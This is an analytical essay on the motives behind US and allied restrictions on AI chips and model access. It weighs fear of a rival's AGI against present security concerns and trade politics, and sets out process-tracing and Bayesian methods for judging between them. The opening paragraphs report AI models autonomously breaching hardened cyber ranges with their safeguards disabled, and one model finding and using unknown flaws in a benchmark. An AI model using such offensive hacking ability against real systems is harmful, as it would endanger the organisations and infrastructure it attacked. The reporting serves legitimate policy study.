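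American models then improved again. By September OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench. The company suspected that the model might have seen the benchmark's flaws in training, so it built a newer set. While working on that set, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

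Zero Energy was still easier than a well-run real network. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

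Outside the laboratory, most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. Woodward and Rogoyski, who wrote before the Zero Energy test, list unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, and conclude that AI does not yet get attackers into systems without such failings. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it too said the attacks exploited old weaknesses. AI had changed the speed, persistence and cost of the attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

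Governments are among the victims. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) names the Canadian government and the European Commission as recent targets of AI-assisted attacks. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took its online services down after an attack in late November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled the attack, but he did not explain how. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) notes that Burnham's office was more cautious. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country in August, but Booz Allen is a contractor that urges Washington to spend more on this kind of technology.

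A government can reduce much of this danger by patching its systems, which weakens the case for restricting models, but the case remains because many organisations will not patch in time. Sullivan cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that planted malicious software in American infrastructure. Such operations target water systems, power grids and pipelines, whose owners often run old equipment they cannot easily replace. Models that make neglected systems easier to attack would help the people behind these operations.

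This evidence is relevant to the decisions of 2026 but hardly at all to those of 2022. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT several weeks after the first chip controls of October 2022. Any official who worried about AI hackers when those controls were issued was predicting a future danger. The present-security explanation for the 2022 controls therefore has to rest on weapons, intelligence and the difficulty of keeping civilian chips out of military hands.

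### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is a Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian industry and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. American officials use it to explain why they do not sell chips to Chinese hospitals while refusing them to the army. Sullivan says that Chinese technology companies have deep ties to the military, so nobody could enforce a condition that chips be used only for civilian purposes. He denies that the controls are meant to deprive Chinese patients of AI doctors, or that they will, but if officials cannot tell the buyers apart, they cannot refuse chips to the army without also refusing them to hospitals.

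Triolo, who regards China's leading AI developers as civilian, thinks Washington has largely misunderstood the policy. In The Cairo Review he also rejects the military argument for restricting Chinese use of data centres abroad. He says firms that work for the Chinese military would never send sensitive data to a foreign cloud, and no government would let them. If he is right, the rule of November 2026 mostly affects civilians. But a military laboratory could train a model abroad on public data, bring the weights home and add its secret data there.

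Even if Triolo is right about the companies today, Sullivan's argument could still hold. American AI developers are also civilian companies, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave four of them contracts worth up to $200 million each. An army doesn't even need a developer's cooperation if the developer publishes its model weights, as DeepSeek does. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. An army can therefore benefit from chips in a purely civilian laboratory, whether or not the government has a policy of military-civil fusion.

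The argument has no obvious limit. If no Chinese buyer is civilian enough, Washington could refuse to sell China anything that an army might use. Sullivan says the aim was to be selective and spare products such as gaming chips, yet the 2023 rule covered Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090. Military-civil fusion would also have been a convenient justification for an official who wanted to slow all Chinese AI. The policy exists and checking buyers is a real problem, but we can't infer from either how much weight officials gave to the Chinese army and how much to Chinese AI in general.

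### Computers, codes and satellites

Governments restricted computing technology long before anyone in power planned for AGI. In 1949 the United States and its allies founded COCOM, a committee that coordinated limits on exports to communist countries until 1994. Its lists included computers and precision machine tools. In the 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway evaded the limits by selling the Soviet Union equipment for milling submarine propellers. American officials feared that Soviet submarines, which were already in service, would become harder to hear.

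Washington also treated strong encryption as a munition until 1996. Software companies such as Netscape sold foreigners a weaker version with 40-bit secret keys. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second could try all 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible keys in about a second, but it would need about 10^19 years for the 128-bit keys in Netscape's American version. The limit directly served intelligence agencies, which wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Washington dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. By then, programmers abroad were writing their own strong encryption.

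In 1998, Congress put commercial satellites under stricter control by moving them back to the munitions list. This followed accusations that American companies, while investigating a failed rocket launch, had helped China improve its missiles.

Supercomputers are the nearest precedent for AI chips. From 1996, American companies needed a licence to sell China a computer that performed more than 2 billion theoretical operations a second if the buyer was military, or 7 billion if civilian. Officials assumed they could tell military buyers from civilian ones. But in 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer sold for civilian use turned up at a military institute in Changsha. This is the problem Sullivan describes, and it arose 18 years before Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy.

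Officials do not need a theory about AGI to restrict a general-purpose technology, though they may have had one in 2022. In the early 1950s, Cold War governments used COCOM's lists to restrict many ordinary industrial goods, not just particular weapons, partly because Washington hoped to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole.

The chip controls also differ from the supercomputer limits, which Washington kept raising as ordinary computers became faster. The supercomputer threshold reached 190 billion operations a second by 2002, and although China stayed behind, it could buy better machines each year. The October 2022 rule included no plan to raise its limits, and BIS soon tightened it. Under a fixed limit, the gap between what Americans and Chinese can buy grows with every new generation of chips. A government that feared only a few known military uses would have less reason to want a growing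 gap, although one that wanted the largest possible military lead might want it very much.

### The bans on DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning, along with a free app. Several governments restricted it within weeks. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data because it considered DeepSeek's answers about how it handled the data inadequate. Taiwan barred government bodies from using DeepSeek, and Australia ordered it off government devices. Several South Korean ministries blocked it too, and the country's privacy regulator then had the company suspend new downloads. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

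None of these governments was competing to build AGI first. They worried about where their citizens' and officials' data went, since Chinese law can oblige companies to help the state's intelligence services. They did not restrict R1's weights, so anyone in Rome or Canberra could still download the model and run it on a private computer. The governments were evidently worried about the service rather than the model's capabilities.

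For the same reason, the bans are poor evidence of why a government would deny its own technology to another country, though they are good evidence that governments act on ordinary security worries about AI. A government that bans a foreign product at home protects its own data but leaves the foreign developer as capable as before. An export control doesn't protect data, and it works only if the other country ends up with less capability than it would otherwise have had.

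Countries that restrict their own exports but have no prospect of building AGI make a better comparison. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan limited sales of advanced chipmaking machines, but Triolo says Washington had dragged both into its competition with China, so they may have been responding more to American pressure than to their own fears. In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its export-control list, citing arms proliferation and national security. American pressure may have played a part there too, since Washington had been investigating how chips made in Taiwan reached Huawei. But China's threat to take Taiwan by force is reason enough for Taiwan to refuse it chips.

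## The case that trade, bargaining and domestic politics explain more

In April 2025 the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it allowed them again. The chip's military usefulness had not changed, and AGI was, if anything, closer. Any explanation of American policy based on fear of China has to account for this quick reversal. Political-economy explanations attribute such shifts to company lobbying and trade talks, which can change a policy within weeks.

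### Keeping the best product or selling it widely

A government may restrict a technology to make its own country richer. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that American policy rests on the assumption that the United States can capture most of the economic windfall from AI by reserving its best models for itself and denying them to rivals.

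Restricting access to AI has some economic logic. Inventors usually keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2% of it since 1948, while consumers received most of the rest. A country that sells its AI to everyone therefore gives foreign users much of the benefit. If only Americans can use the best models, American businesses alone become more productive and can undercut foreign competitors.

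This works only while foreigners have nothing nearly as good, and Graylin and Rosenwasser think foreigners already have close alternatives. They report that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. By 2026 they had about 61% of usage among the top models there. The day after the June order on Anthropic's models, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model and advertised it as free of borders. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) argues that even the first laboratory to reach AGI would not capture the tens of trillions of dollars it is chasing. An earlier essay in The Cipher Brief, *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, argues that the gains go to whichever country spreads AI through its economy fastest.

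Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, while many businesses buy directly from a developer, so OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the market. Z.ai cannot have built a model in a day, so the order can have affected only the timing and advertising of the release. Graylin and Rosenwasser attribute the assumption to Washington without quoting anyone. They also concede that a model with strong hacking abilities could give an attacker real advantages, which is a security reason for the same order.

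Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has publicly used commercial reasoning to defend selling chips to China rather than restricting them. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), he told CNBC that Washington wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (American chips and the software that runs on them). Chinese officials were so offended that they told developers not to buy the H20 chip.

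Commercial advantage can justify opposite policies. Suppose a chip sale earns Nvidia $10 billion but helps Chinese developers take $4 billion of business from American ones. A government that cares only about national income would approve the sale, but would refuse it if the loss were $14 billion. Nobody knows how large the loss would be, so a commercial motive can explain almost any decision after the fact. The commercial explanation gives a firmer prediction if we assume that a government sells what its rivals could soon make themselves, withholds what they cannot replace, and keeps serving paying customers in friendly countries. The June order does not fit this prediction well, because it kept Anthropic's two most capable models from all foreigners, including paying customers in friendly countries.

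### Chokepoints as bargaining assets

Governments can also restrict access to something so that they can trade that access later. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains what gives a state this leverage. Money, goods and information cross borders through networks, and large networks tend to develop hubs on which everyone else depends. A state with legal authority over a hub can spy on what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect), provided it has domestic institutions that let it give orders to the hub's owners. When the paper was written, the United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system that banks use for international payments. On the internet, the United States could only spy, because it had no institutions for ordering companies to cut other countries off.

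Nvidia sells more than 85% of the world's AI chips, and Washington can use BIS's licensing powers to cut off the company's customers. The Commerce Department did not claim the power to license access to models that run on their developers' own computers until June 2026. But a government that cuts people off loses its view of what they are doing. Anthropic could detect the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 only because the hackers were using its service.

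China can also restrict supplies that other countries need. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that it refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, motors and many weapons. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, written after a trade deal in June 2025, says the United States was learning what it was like to have its own methods used against it. That October, China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths. Within weeks, it suspended them for a year in exchange for a one-year suspension of a new US rule that extended the American export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it.

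A government that holds a restriction for leverage will lift it in return for a good enough offer, but one that fears a rival's AGI should refuse, because no concession would make up for lasting domination and no promise would be safe to rely on. The autumn deal left the main limits on advanced chips in place, so bargaining explains what happened to the blacklist rule better than it explains those limits.

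Using export controls also reduces the leverage they provide. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership*, found that after BIS put Chinese companies and institutions on its export-control lists, the Chinese firms turned to new suppliers at home and bought more from foreign companies that the American rules did not cover. A government that mainly wanted leverage would do better to threaten restrictions, or to impose them briefly, but Washington has kept Nvidia's best chips from China since October 2022.

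### Lobbyists, officials and elections

Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its lobbyists from 4 to 34, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. This increase may help explain why Washington loosened its export controls in 2025, but not why it imposed them, because the controls came first. Phenomenal World credits the return of the H20 chip to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who personally lobbied President Trump. A former official of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, told CBS News that Nvidia would not even let the group say it recognised the government's security concerns.

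Other companies have lobbied for tighter limits. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic backed the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill that would have made chipmakers satisfy American demand before selling to China and other countries under an arms embargo. Big American buyers would have gained priority, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argues that the bill also covered older chips that posed no threat to national security. Nvidia lobbied against the bill and lawmakers set it aside, according to 3DTested. Each company wanted the rule that suited its business, since Nvidia sells chips and the bill's supporters buy them or compete with Chinese developers who do.

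Officials also have their own interests, and an agency may prefer to focus on dangers it already has the tools to control. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that Washington came to treat computing power as a measure of danger partly because BIS knew how to write limits on chips and enforce them through licences. Intentions and military uses are much harder to measure. Yet Ukraine's army uses AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200, one of Nvidia's advanced data-centre chips. Limits on the best chips do little to restrict such weapons. Gupta and Reddie treat this mismatch as a failure of measurement. It could equally mean that officials were worried about frontier models rather than drones, and the paper does not show that BIS was trying to enlarge its own role.

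Elections can change policy even when the danger has not changed. In November 2026 members of both parties pressed Congress to add three bills to the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) says the bills would act against chip smuggling, give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips, and make allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Senate had already included all three in its version. They gained new momentum from the Democrats' victory in both chambers and a scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang, which involved espionage allegations that Beijing rejects. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* says the Democrats won partly by opposing the AI industry, and that the White House's alliance with Nvidia had helped to stall earlier efforts. Politics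 explains why the bills advanced that month, because the smuggling was an older problem that the Commerce Department had been investigating since 2024.

A government may also restrict a product because it is in a dispute with the company that makes it. RUSI thinks Washington singled out Anthropic, which was already in dispute with the Pentagon, to show what it could do to any AI developer. If so, a company's relations with the White House should predict restrictions better than its models' abilities do, and an equally dangerous model from a friendlier company should go unrestricted.

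### Securitisation

In the 1990s Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and others in Copenhagen developed a theory of how an issue becomes a security matter, a process they called securitisation. Someone with authority presents the issue, which can be migration or disease as well as an enemy army, as a threat to survival. If the audience accepts this, the government can take exceptional measures that people would otherwise resist, and a small group can decide on them without the usual debate.

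RUSI applies the idea to frontier model access. Officials and developers now call models "capabilities", and Britain and the United States have renamed or rebuilt their AI safety institutes around security. An executive order of 2 June 2026 arranged for the American government to examine some models before anyone else outside the developer. Developers take part voluntarily, but a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so outsiders cannot challenge the criteria. The European Union's AI Office can demand access to models, but a published law sets out its powers. RUSI accepts that frontier models deserve some attention from security officials, but objects that a few people are deciding who may use them, on terms that nobody else can see.

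Securitisation is a way of making decisions, and it can accompany any motive. An official who fears Chinese AGI will call it a matter of survival, but so might one who wants to stop an imminent cyberattack or punish a company without having to defend the decision in public. Developers use the same language for their own purposes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American AI companies invoked the rivalry with China when they asked for relief from regulation, and offered the government voluntary cooperation in return. We can therefore infer little about officials' motives from a secretive decision made in the name of security, except that their public reasons may be incomplete.

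Gupta and Reddie go further and say that "security" became a label for whatever limit was convenient. When the Commerce Department abandoned the worldwide licensing system in May 2025, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy, and did not argue that the dangers behind the rule had passed. That December the administration approved sales of the H200 to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that the aim of the controls shifted from preventing threats to industrial bargaining because nobody had defined the harm they were meant to prevent. But a new president took office between the rule's introduction and its withdrawal, and two administrations with different priorities would have produced much the same record even if each had a clear aim.

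### Restrictions that industry opposes

The licensing system of January 2025 is hard to explain by commerce or lobbying. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against it and failed (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia earned more abroad than at home, with 17% of its revenue coming from China. *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), an Oracle executive's attack on the draft, predicted that it would be remembered as one of the most destructive rules ever to hit the American technology industry. On the day the rule was published, trade associations complained in a letter to President Biden that agencies were rushing out complex rules in his last days in office and bypassing normal procedures (NFTC, *Export Controls Rulemaking*, 2025).

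Nvidia sells chips while Microsoft and Oracle buy them, so the rule was not a win for one branch of the industry over another. Some developers stood to gain from a chip shortage abroad, and Anthropic supported the rule that April while asking for changes, but this is weak evidence that developers caused it. An administration with a week left in office also had little to gain from pleasing companies, although it may have wanted to constrain its successor.

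Crosignani and colleagues measured what such restrictions can cost by comparing American companies that supplied newly listed Chinese firms with similar companies that did not. The suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% more than market movements would explain, an average loss of $857 million each and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, and over the next three years they did not make up for the loss with new customers at home or in friendly countries. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* adds that buyers elsewhere may avoid American suppliers for fear of future restrictions. These estimates concern lists of particular Chinese firms and institutions, not the 2022 limits on chips, but they show that a government can persist with export controls that are expensive for its own industry.

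Export restrictions that hurt exporters may still benefit the country. Crosignani and colleagues cite one theoretical model in which a dominant power does best by restricting exports even though some of its own companies lose value, and another in which broad limits on semiconductor sales raise national welfare. The exporters' losses are therefore strong evidence against the idea that the affected companies wrote the policy, but much weaker evidence against the idea that officials were pursuing a national economic advantage.

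### When wealth is the feared source of power

The bill to stop allies from selling chipmaking equipment to China would slow China's chipmakers. It would also end an advantage that Dutch and Japanese companies have over American companies that already face controls. A senator could vote for it for either reason. Phenomenal World argues that the Biden administration had already erased the distinction between economic interest and national security when it used rivalry with China to justify heavy public spending on industry. Officials who think this way may not have separate commercial and security motives.

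The overlap with the dominance explanation is even greater. RAND has modelled competing blocs that differ in how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware and capital they have. The blocs converge under some assumptions, but under others the gap grows until the follower can no longer catch up through competition or a change of policy. This can happen because better AI speeds up AI research, or because widespread use brings in money that the leader invests in more AI. In the second case, a country could gain a lasting advantage by selling ordinary products, without a sudden breakthrough.

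A government that expected this would try to protect its companies' sales, as a purely commercial one would, but the two should respond differently to compensation. If Washington cares only about income, a large enough share of the profits from chip sales to China should satisfy it. If it fears the power that wealth will eventually buy, the payment helps only if it strengthens the United States more than the chips strengthen China.

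## What evidence could tell the motives apart

A single limit on chips can serve almost every purpose described so far. The October 2022 rule restricted American help to Chinese factories that make chips with finFET transistors, the fin-shaped switches in modern processors. According to Lawfare, a chipmaker that cannot make finFETs will struggle to produce more advanced chips, and the resulting lack of computing power holds back AI training, weapons development, supercomputers and surveillance. An official who cared about any one of these had a reason to support the limit, as did one who only wanted less competition from Chinese chipmakers.

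The wording of a rule rarely reveals the motive behind it, since officials would cite much the same legal grounds whatever they feared. Officials also reinterpret their past motives, and can do so without lying. AI had improved enormously by 2025, which gave anyone who had backed the 2022 controls a reason to remember expecting that progress, but those who had to defend the controls to people sceptical about AGI had a reason to remember worrying about missiles instead.

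### Four possibilities for one decision

A motive explains a decision if officials would have decided differently without it. One question is whether officials would still have imposed the restriction if they had their present security concerns but did not fear a rival's AGI. The other is whether they would have imposed it if they had that fear but no present concerns. Each answer can be yes or no, which gives four possibilities.

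| | Would they act without AGI fear? | Would they act without present concerns? |
|---|---|---|
| Only AGI fear was needed | No | Yes |
| Only present concerns were needed | Yes | No |
| Either was enough | Yes | Yes |
| Both were needed together | No | No |

If officials would have acted with neither motive, the explanation must lie in trade, bargaining or domestic politics.

Whether either motive alone is enough to explain a restriction can depend on how much the restriction costs. Suppose officials restrict chips whenever they expect the benefits to exceed the cost, which is $10 billion. If they value slowing a rival's AGI at $6 billion and hindering its weapons laboratories at another $6 billion, they need both reasons. If they value each at $12 billion, either is enough. But if a stricter version costs $20 billion and brings the same benefits, they need both again. The reasons Washington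 "restricted chips" may therefore differ between a refusal to supply weapons laboratories and a limit on sales to all of China.

Evidence for one motive is evidence against the other only if the two explanations exclude each other. People who argue about motives often assume they do, but Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, says such pairs are exceedingly rare in social science. Collier (2011), in *Teaching Process Tracing*, uses Zaks's terms for the alternatives. "Coincident" explanations work independently, so confirming one does not test the other. "Congruent" explanations produce the outcome jointly. A memo proving that officials feared Chinese AGI would therefore leave open whether their worries about the Chinese army would have been enough to cause the restrictions.

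Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend rewriting mixed motives as mutually exclusive hypotheses. Their example is a president who breaks a promise to protect domestic industry, either for the voters' good or for private gain. They replace the two motives with five mixtures, ranging from almost entirely one to almost entirely the other. Likewise, only one of the four possibilities for AI restrictions can be true of a given decision.

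Officials in the same government may also have different motives. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that some colleagues were certain the scaling laws would hold, while he thought it only a strong possibility. A proposal may reach the president only because a few advisers share a fear, even if that fear has no effect on whether he signs it.

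### Four tests

Political scientists use process tracing to find the causes of single events. They work out what evidence each explanation should have left and then look for it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which differ in whether failing rules out an explanation and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that in September 2022 Jake Sullivan called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. Either fear of Chinese AGI or a desire for better missiles might well lead someone to say this. Several such clues together can be stronger evidence if they support the same explanation.

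A hoop test can rule out an explanation but can't confirm one. For example, a fear can have caused a decision only if officials already had it when they decided. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that Biden had approved the chip controls by early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The explanation that ChatGPT frightened US officials into the controls therefore fails the test. Fear of AGI in general passes, because researchers had published scaling laws in 2020 and some of Biden's advisers knew about them, though this doesn't show that the advisers acted on what they knew.

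A smoking gun strongly confirms an explanation, but its absence weakens the explanation only modestly. Minutes showing that officials chose a chip threshold to stop China from training an AGI would count. The lack of such minutes in public means little, since governments keep most of them secret. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that in 2022 Sullivan organised a planning exercise on how an AI arms race with China might turn out, with trade wars, real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI among the outcomes. The exercise points towards the AGI motive but falls short of a smoking gun, because governments rehearse many events that never influence their policy. It also cannot have influenced Biden's approval of the controls if it took place after that approval.

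Finally, a doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Suppose advisers offered a president two workable options, denying chips to Chinese weapons laboratories or to the whole country. If he wrote on the memo that the narrow option would have been enough if not for the danger of Chinese AGI, we would know that he would not have chosen the wider one without that fear. Researchers seldom find a document like that. Collier suggests combining weaker tests instead, as Sherlock Holmes does when he rules out two human suspects in a killing and concludes that the horse did it. Holmes could reason by elimination because there was only one culprit, but more than one motive can contribute to a restriction.

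The strength of a test depends on the researcher's assumptions. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", the dead man had a surgical knife with him. Collier treats the knife as a "smoking gun" (strong evidence) for a plan to injure the horse if such knives are extremely unusual, but as a "straw in the wind" (weak evidence) if they are only somewhat unusual. Similarly, a mention of AGI in a White House paper from 2022 would be stronger evidence of the AGI motive than one from 2026, when officials use such words for ordinary chips.

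### What each explanation predicts

We can't observe what officials would have done in 2022 if they had never heard of AGI. Some philosophers therefore doubt that evidence from a single case can show what caused what, and recommend comparing it with similar cases where the supposed cause was absent. For chip controls, it is hard to find cases that are similar enough. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (Wang 2026) offers a partial solution. Different causes may lead to the same kind of event, but features such as its timing, duration or pace usually differ depending on the cause. For instance, if the Great Recession helped Europe's populist parties, they should have gained most in the regions it hurt most.

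The table applies this idea to AI restrictions by describing what a government would do if it acted on one motive alone and mostly got its way.

| Feature | Fear of a rival's AGI | Present security | Political economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical threshold | Computing power or model abilities near the frontier, where the next advances will come from | Whatever a known weapon, code-breaking task or cyberattack requires, even if it is far from the frontier | Products that rivals cannot yet replace, or that a favoured company does not sell |
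| Targets | Any country that could reach AGI first, and allies that might leak chips or weights to it | Hostile states, armed groups and their suppliers, with trusted allies exempt | Commercial competitors, including allies, with exceptions for those who pay or make concessions |
| Duration | Until the race is over or the fear fades, with limits that let the gap grow | Until defences improve or the technology is so common that denial is pointless | Until a deal, an election or a change in the market |
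| Willingness to trade it away | Almost none | Some, in return for inspections or safeguards that reduce the specific danger | High, if the offer is good enough |
| Response to news about AI progress | Tighter after signs that AGI is near, looser if progress stalls | Tighter after a new dangerous ability or an attack, with little interest in general progress | Depends on sales, market shares and lobbying |
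| Policy at home | Faster AI development and strict protection of model weights | Better defences, testing of models and limits on dangerous uses by citizens too | Subsidies, export promotion or a share of companies' revenue |

The rows on trading and on news about AI progress should separate the motives best. If forecasters moved their date for AGI from 2030 to 2050, a government that feared only AGI should loosen a costly restriction, while one worried about missiles should hardly react. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* connects later timelines to looser restrictions in its title.

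The row on targets is less useful. Whether a government fears a hostile AGI or present weapons, it may leave a friendly country alone or restrict it because smugglers operate there. Even a rule that covers allies might be broad only because officials did not have time to write a narrower one.

Technical thresholds can mislead because officials make mistakes. Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he would have liked the 2022 rule to use performance density (a chip's computing performance relative to its area), which BIS adopted only in 2023. A reader who took the 2022 threshold as an exact statement of what officials feared would mistake this error for a choice. Compromise can also produce a moderate rule even when a government's advisers are very frightened. Buchanan describes his own view as "maximalist", but says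 Sullivan had to weigh concerns that Buchanan did not.

### An example with invented numbers

A researcher who has several pieces of evidence also needs a way to combine them. Bayes' rule says how far each one should change the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under hypothesis A ÷ its probability under hypothesis B)

Hypothesis A is that a restriction required fear of AGI-enabled dominance, either alone or together with present security concerns. Hypothesis B is that present security concerns were enough on their own, whether or not fear of AGI-enabled dominance would also have been enough. If we leave trade and politics aside, exactly one of these hypotheses must be true. All the probabilities below are invented for illustration.

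We start at even odds, 1 to 1, that officials needed fear of AGI to restrict access rather than acting on present concerns alone. The published rule then cites the modelling of weapons. Officials would very probably cite this ground if present concerns sufficed, say with probability 0.95. They would probably also cite it if they had needed fear of AGI, say with probability 0.80, because the ground is true and the law recognises it. The odds that they needed fear of AGI fall to 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.84, so the official justification barely changes our estimate.

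Next, a former official testifies that the expected scaling of AI determined when the government acted. We assign this testimony a probability of 0.6 if AGI fear was needed and 0.2 if present concerns sufficed. The second figure is well above zero because an official who expected only better military software might say the same thing. The odds that AGI fear was needed rise to 0.84 × 3, or about 2.5 to 1, a probability of 72%.

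Some years later, Washington sells China some of the restricted chips. This seems unlikely if the government had needed fear of AGI to impose the limit, so we assume a probability of 0.2. We assume 0.5 if present concerns were enough, since a government worried about particular military uses might accept sales with safeguards. Multiplying the previous odds of 2.5 by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, brings them back to about even.

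That last step is reasonable only if the officials who imposed the restriction also made the sales. If a different administration made them, the sales depend on what that administration believes and wants, while the hypotheses are about what its predecessors needed. If the new administration had a 0.4 probability of selling the chips whatever its predecessors' motive, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1 and the odds stay at 2.5.

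*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this problem in connection with promises between states. Formal models often give each state a fixed "type", meaning hidden characteristics such as how aggressive it is, but a state's type can change when new people take office or when the same people change their minds. The sales could still be weak evidence of the earlier motive if some staff remained and influenced the new policy. McGuire, for example, was a civil servant under both Biden and Trump. If this continuity made the ratio 0.9 rather than 1, the probability would fall from 72% to 69%. The sales are much better evidence of what the people who approved them cared about.

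Fairfield and Charman advise treating testimony as the fact that a particular person made a claim, and asking how likely that person was to make it under each hypothesis. If former officials like to appear far-sighted, the probability of the testimony under B might be 0.4 instead of 0.2. The odds after the testimony would then be only about 1.3 to 1, a probability of 56%.

A second witness from the same team should also count for less than the first, because former colleagues know each other's stories. Once one has given this account, another might repeat it with probability 0.9 under A and 0.7 under B, which would raise the odds only to about 3.2, or 76%. Multiplying the odds by three again, as if the two accounts were independent, would raise them to 7.6, or 88%.

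Fairfield and Charman would drop the four named tests because evidence differs in strength by degrees. A smoking gun is evidence that would be very unlikely if the rival hypothesis were true. They measure strength in decibels, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as decisive. The first witness in the example provides less than 5 decibels.

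They also admit that the numbers in this kind of research are partly arbitrary. An answer of 72% looks more precise than the guesses behind it, but writing the guesses down lets a critic point out which one is wrong. In *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett (2022) reports a colleague's remark that researchers had to make these judgements anyway and that Bayesian analysis makes them visible.

### Which sources deserve most weight

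Some scholars doubt that officials' statements can reveal motives at all. The political scientist Nathaniel Beck dismissed a well-known study of why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. The study relied on what policymakers said about their decisions, and in his view it showed only what they said. Collier disagrees, noting that the study also quotes officials who objected to the moral taboo on nuclear weapons. People who resent an influence have little reason to invent it. For the same reason, an official who opposed chip controls and complained at the time about colleagues obsessed with AGI would be a valuable witness.

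Sources deserve more trust the closer their authors were to the decision, the earlier they wrote and the less they had to gain. Internal memoranda therefore usually deserve the most trust. They are not written for the public, and they may record options that officials rejected. They can still mislead, because an adviser who wants a president's approval will use whichever argument he thinks the president will like. A more serious problem is that most remain secret, and a journalist's summary of a meeting is weaker evidence than its minutes.

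Public statements from the time of the decision, such as Sullivan's speech of September 2022, come next. Officials choose them for an audience, but cannot adjust them to later events.

Rule texts show exactly what a government did, so they are the best source for the thresholds and targets in the table. They are weaker evidence of motive, because lawyers draft the stated reasons to survive a challenge. Governments also do not always publish the text. Anthropic received the June 2026 order as a private letter, and McGuire noted on ChinaTalk that some of its details were still not public.

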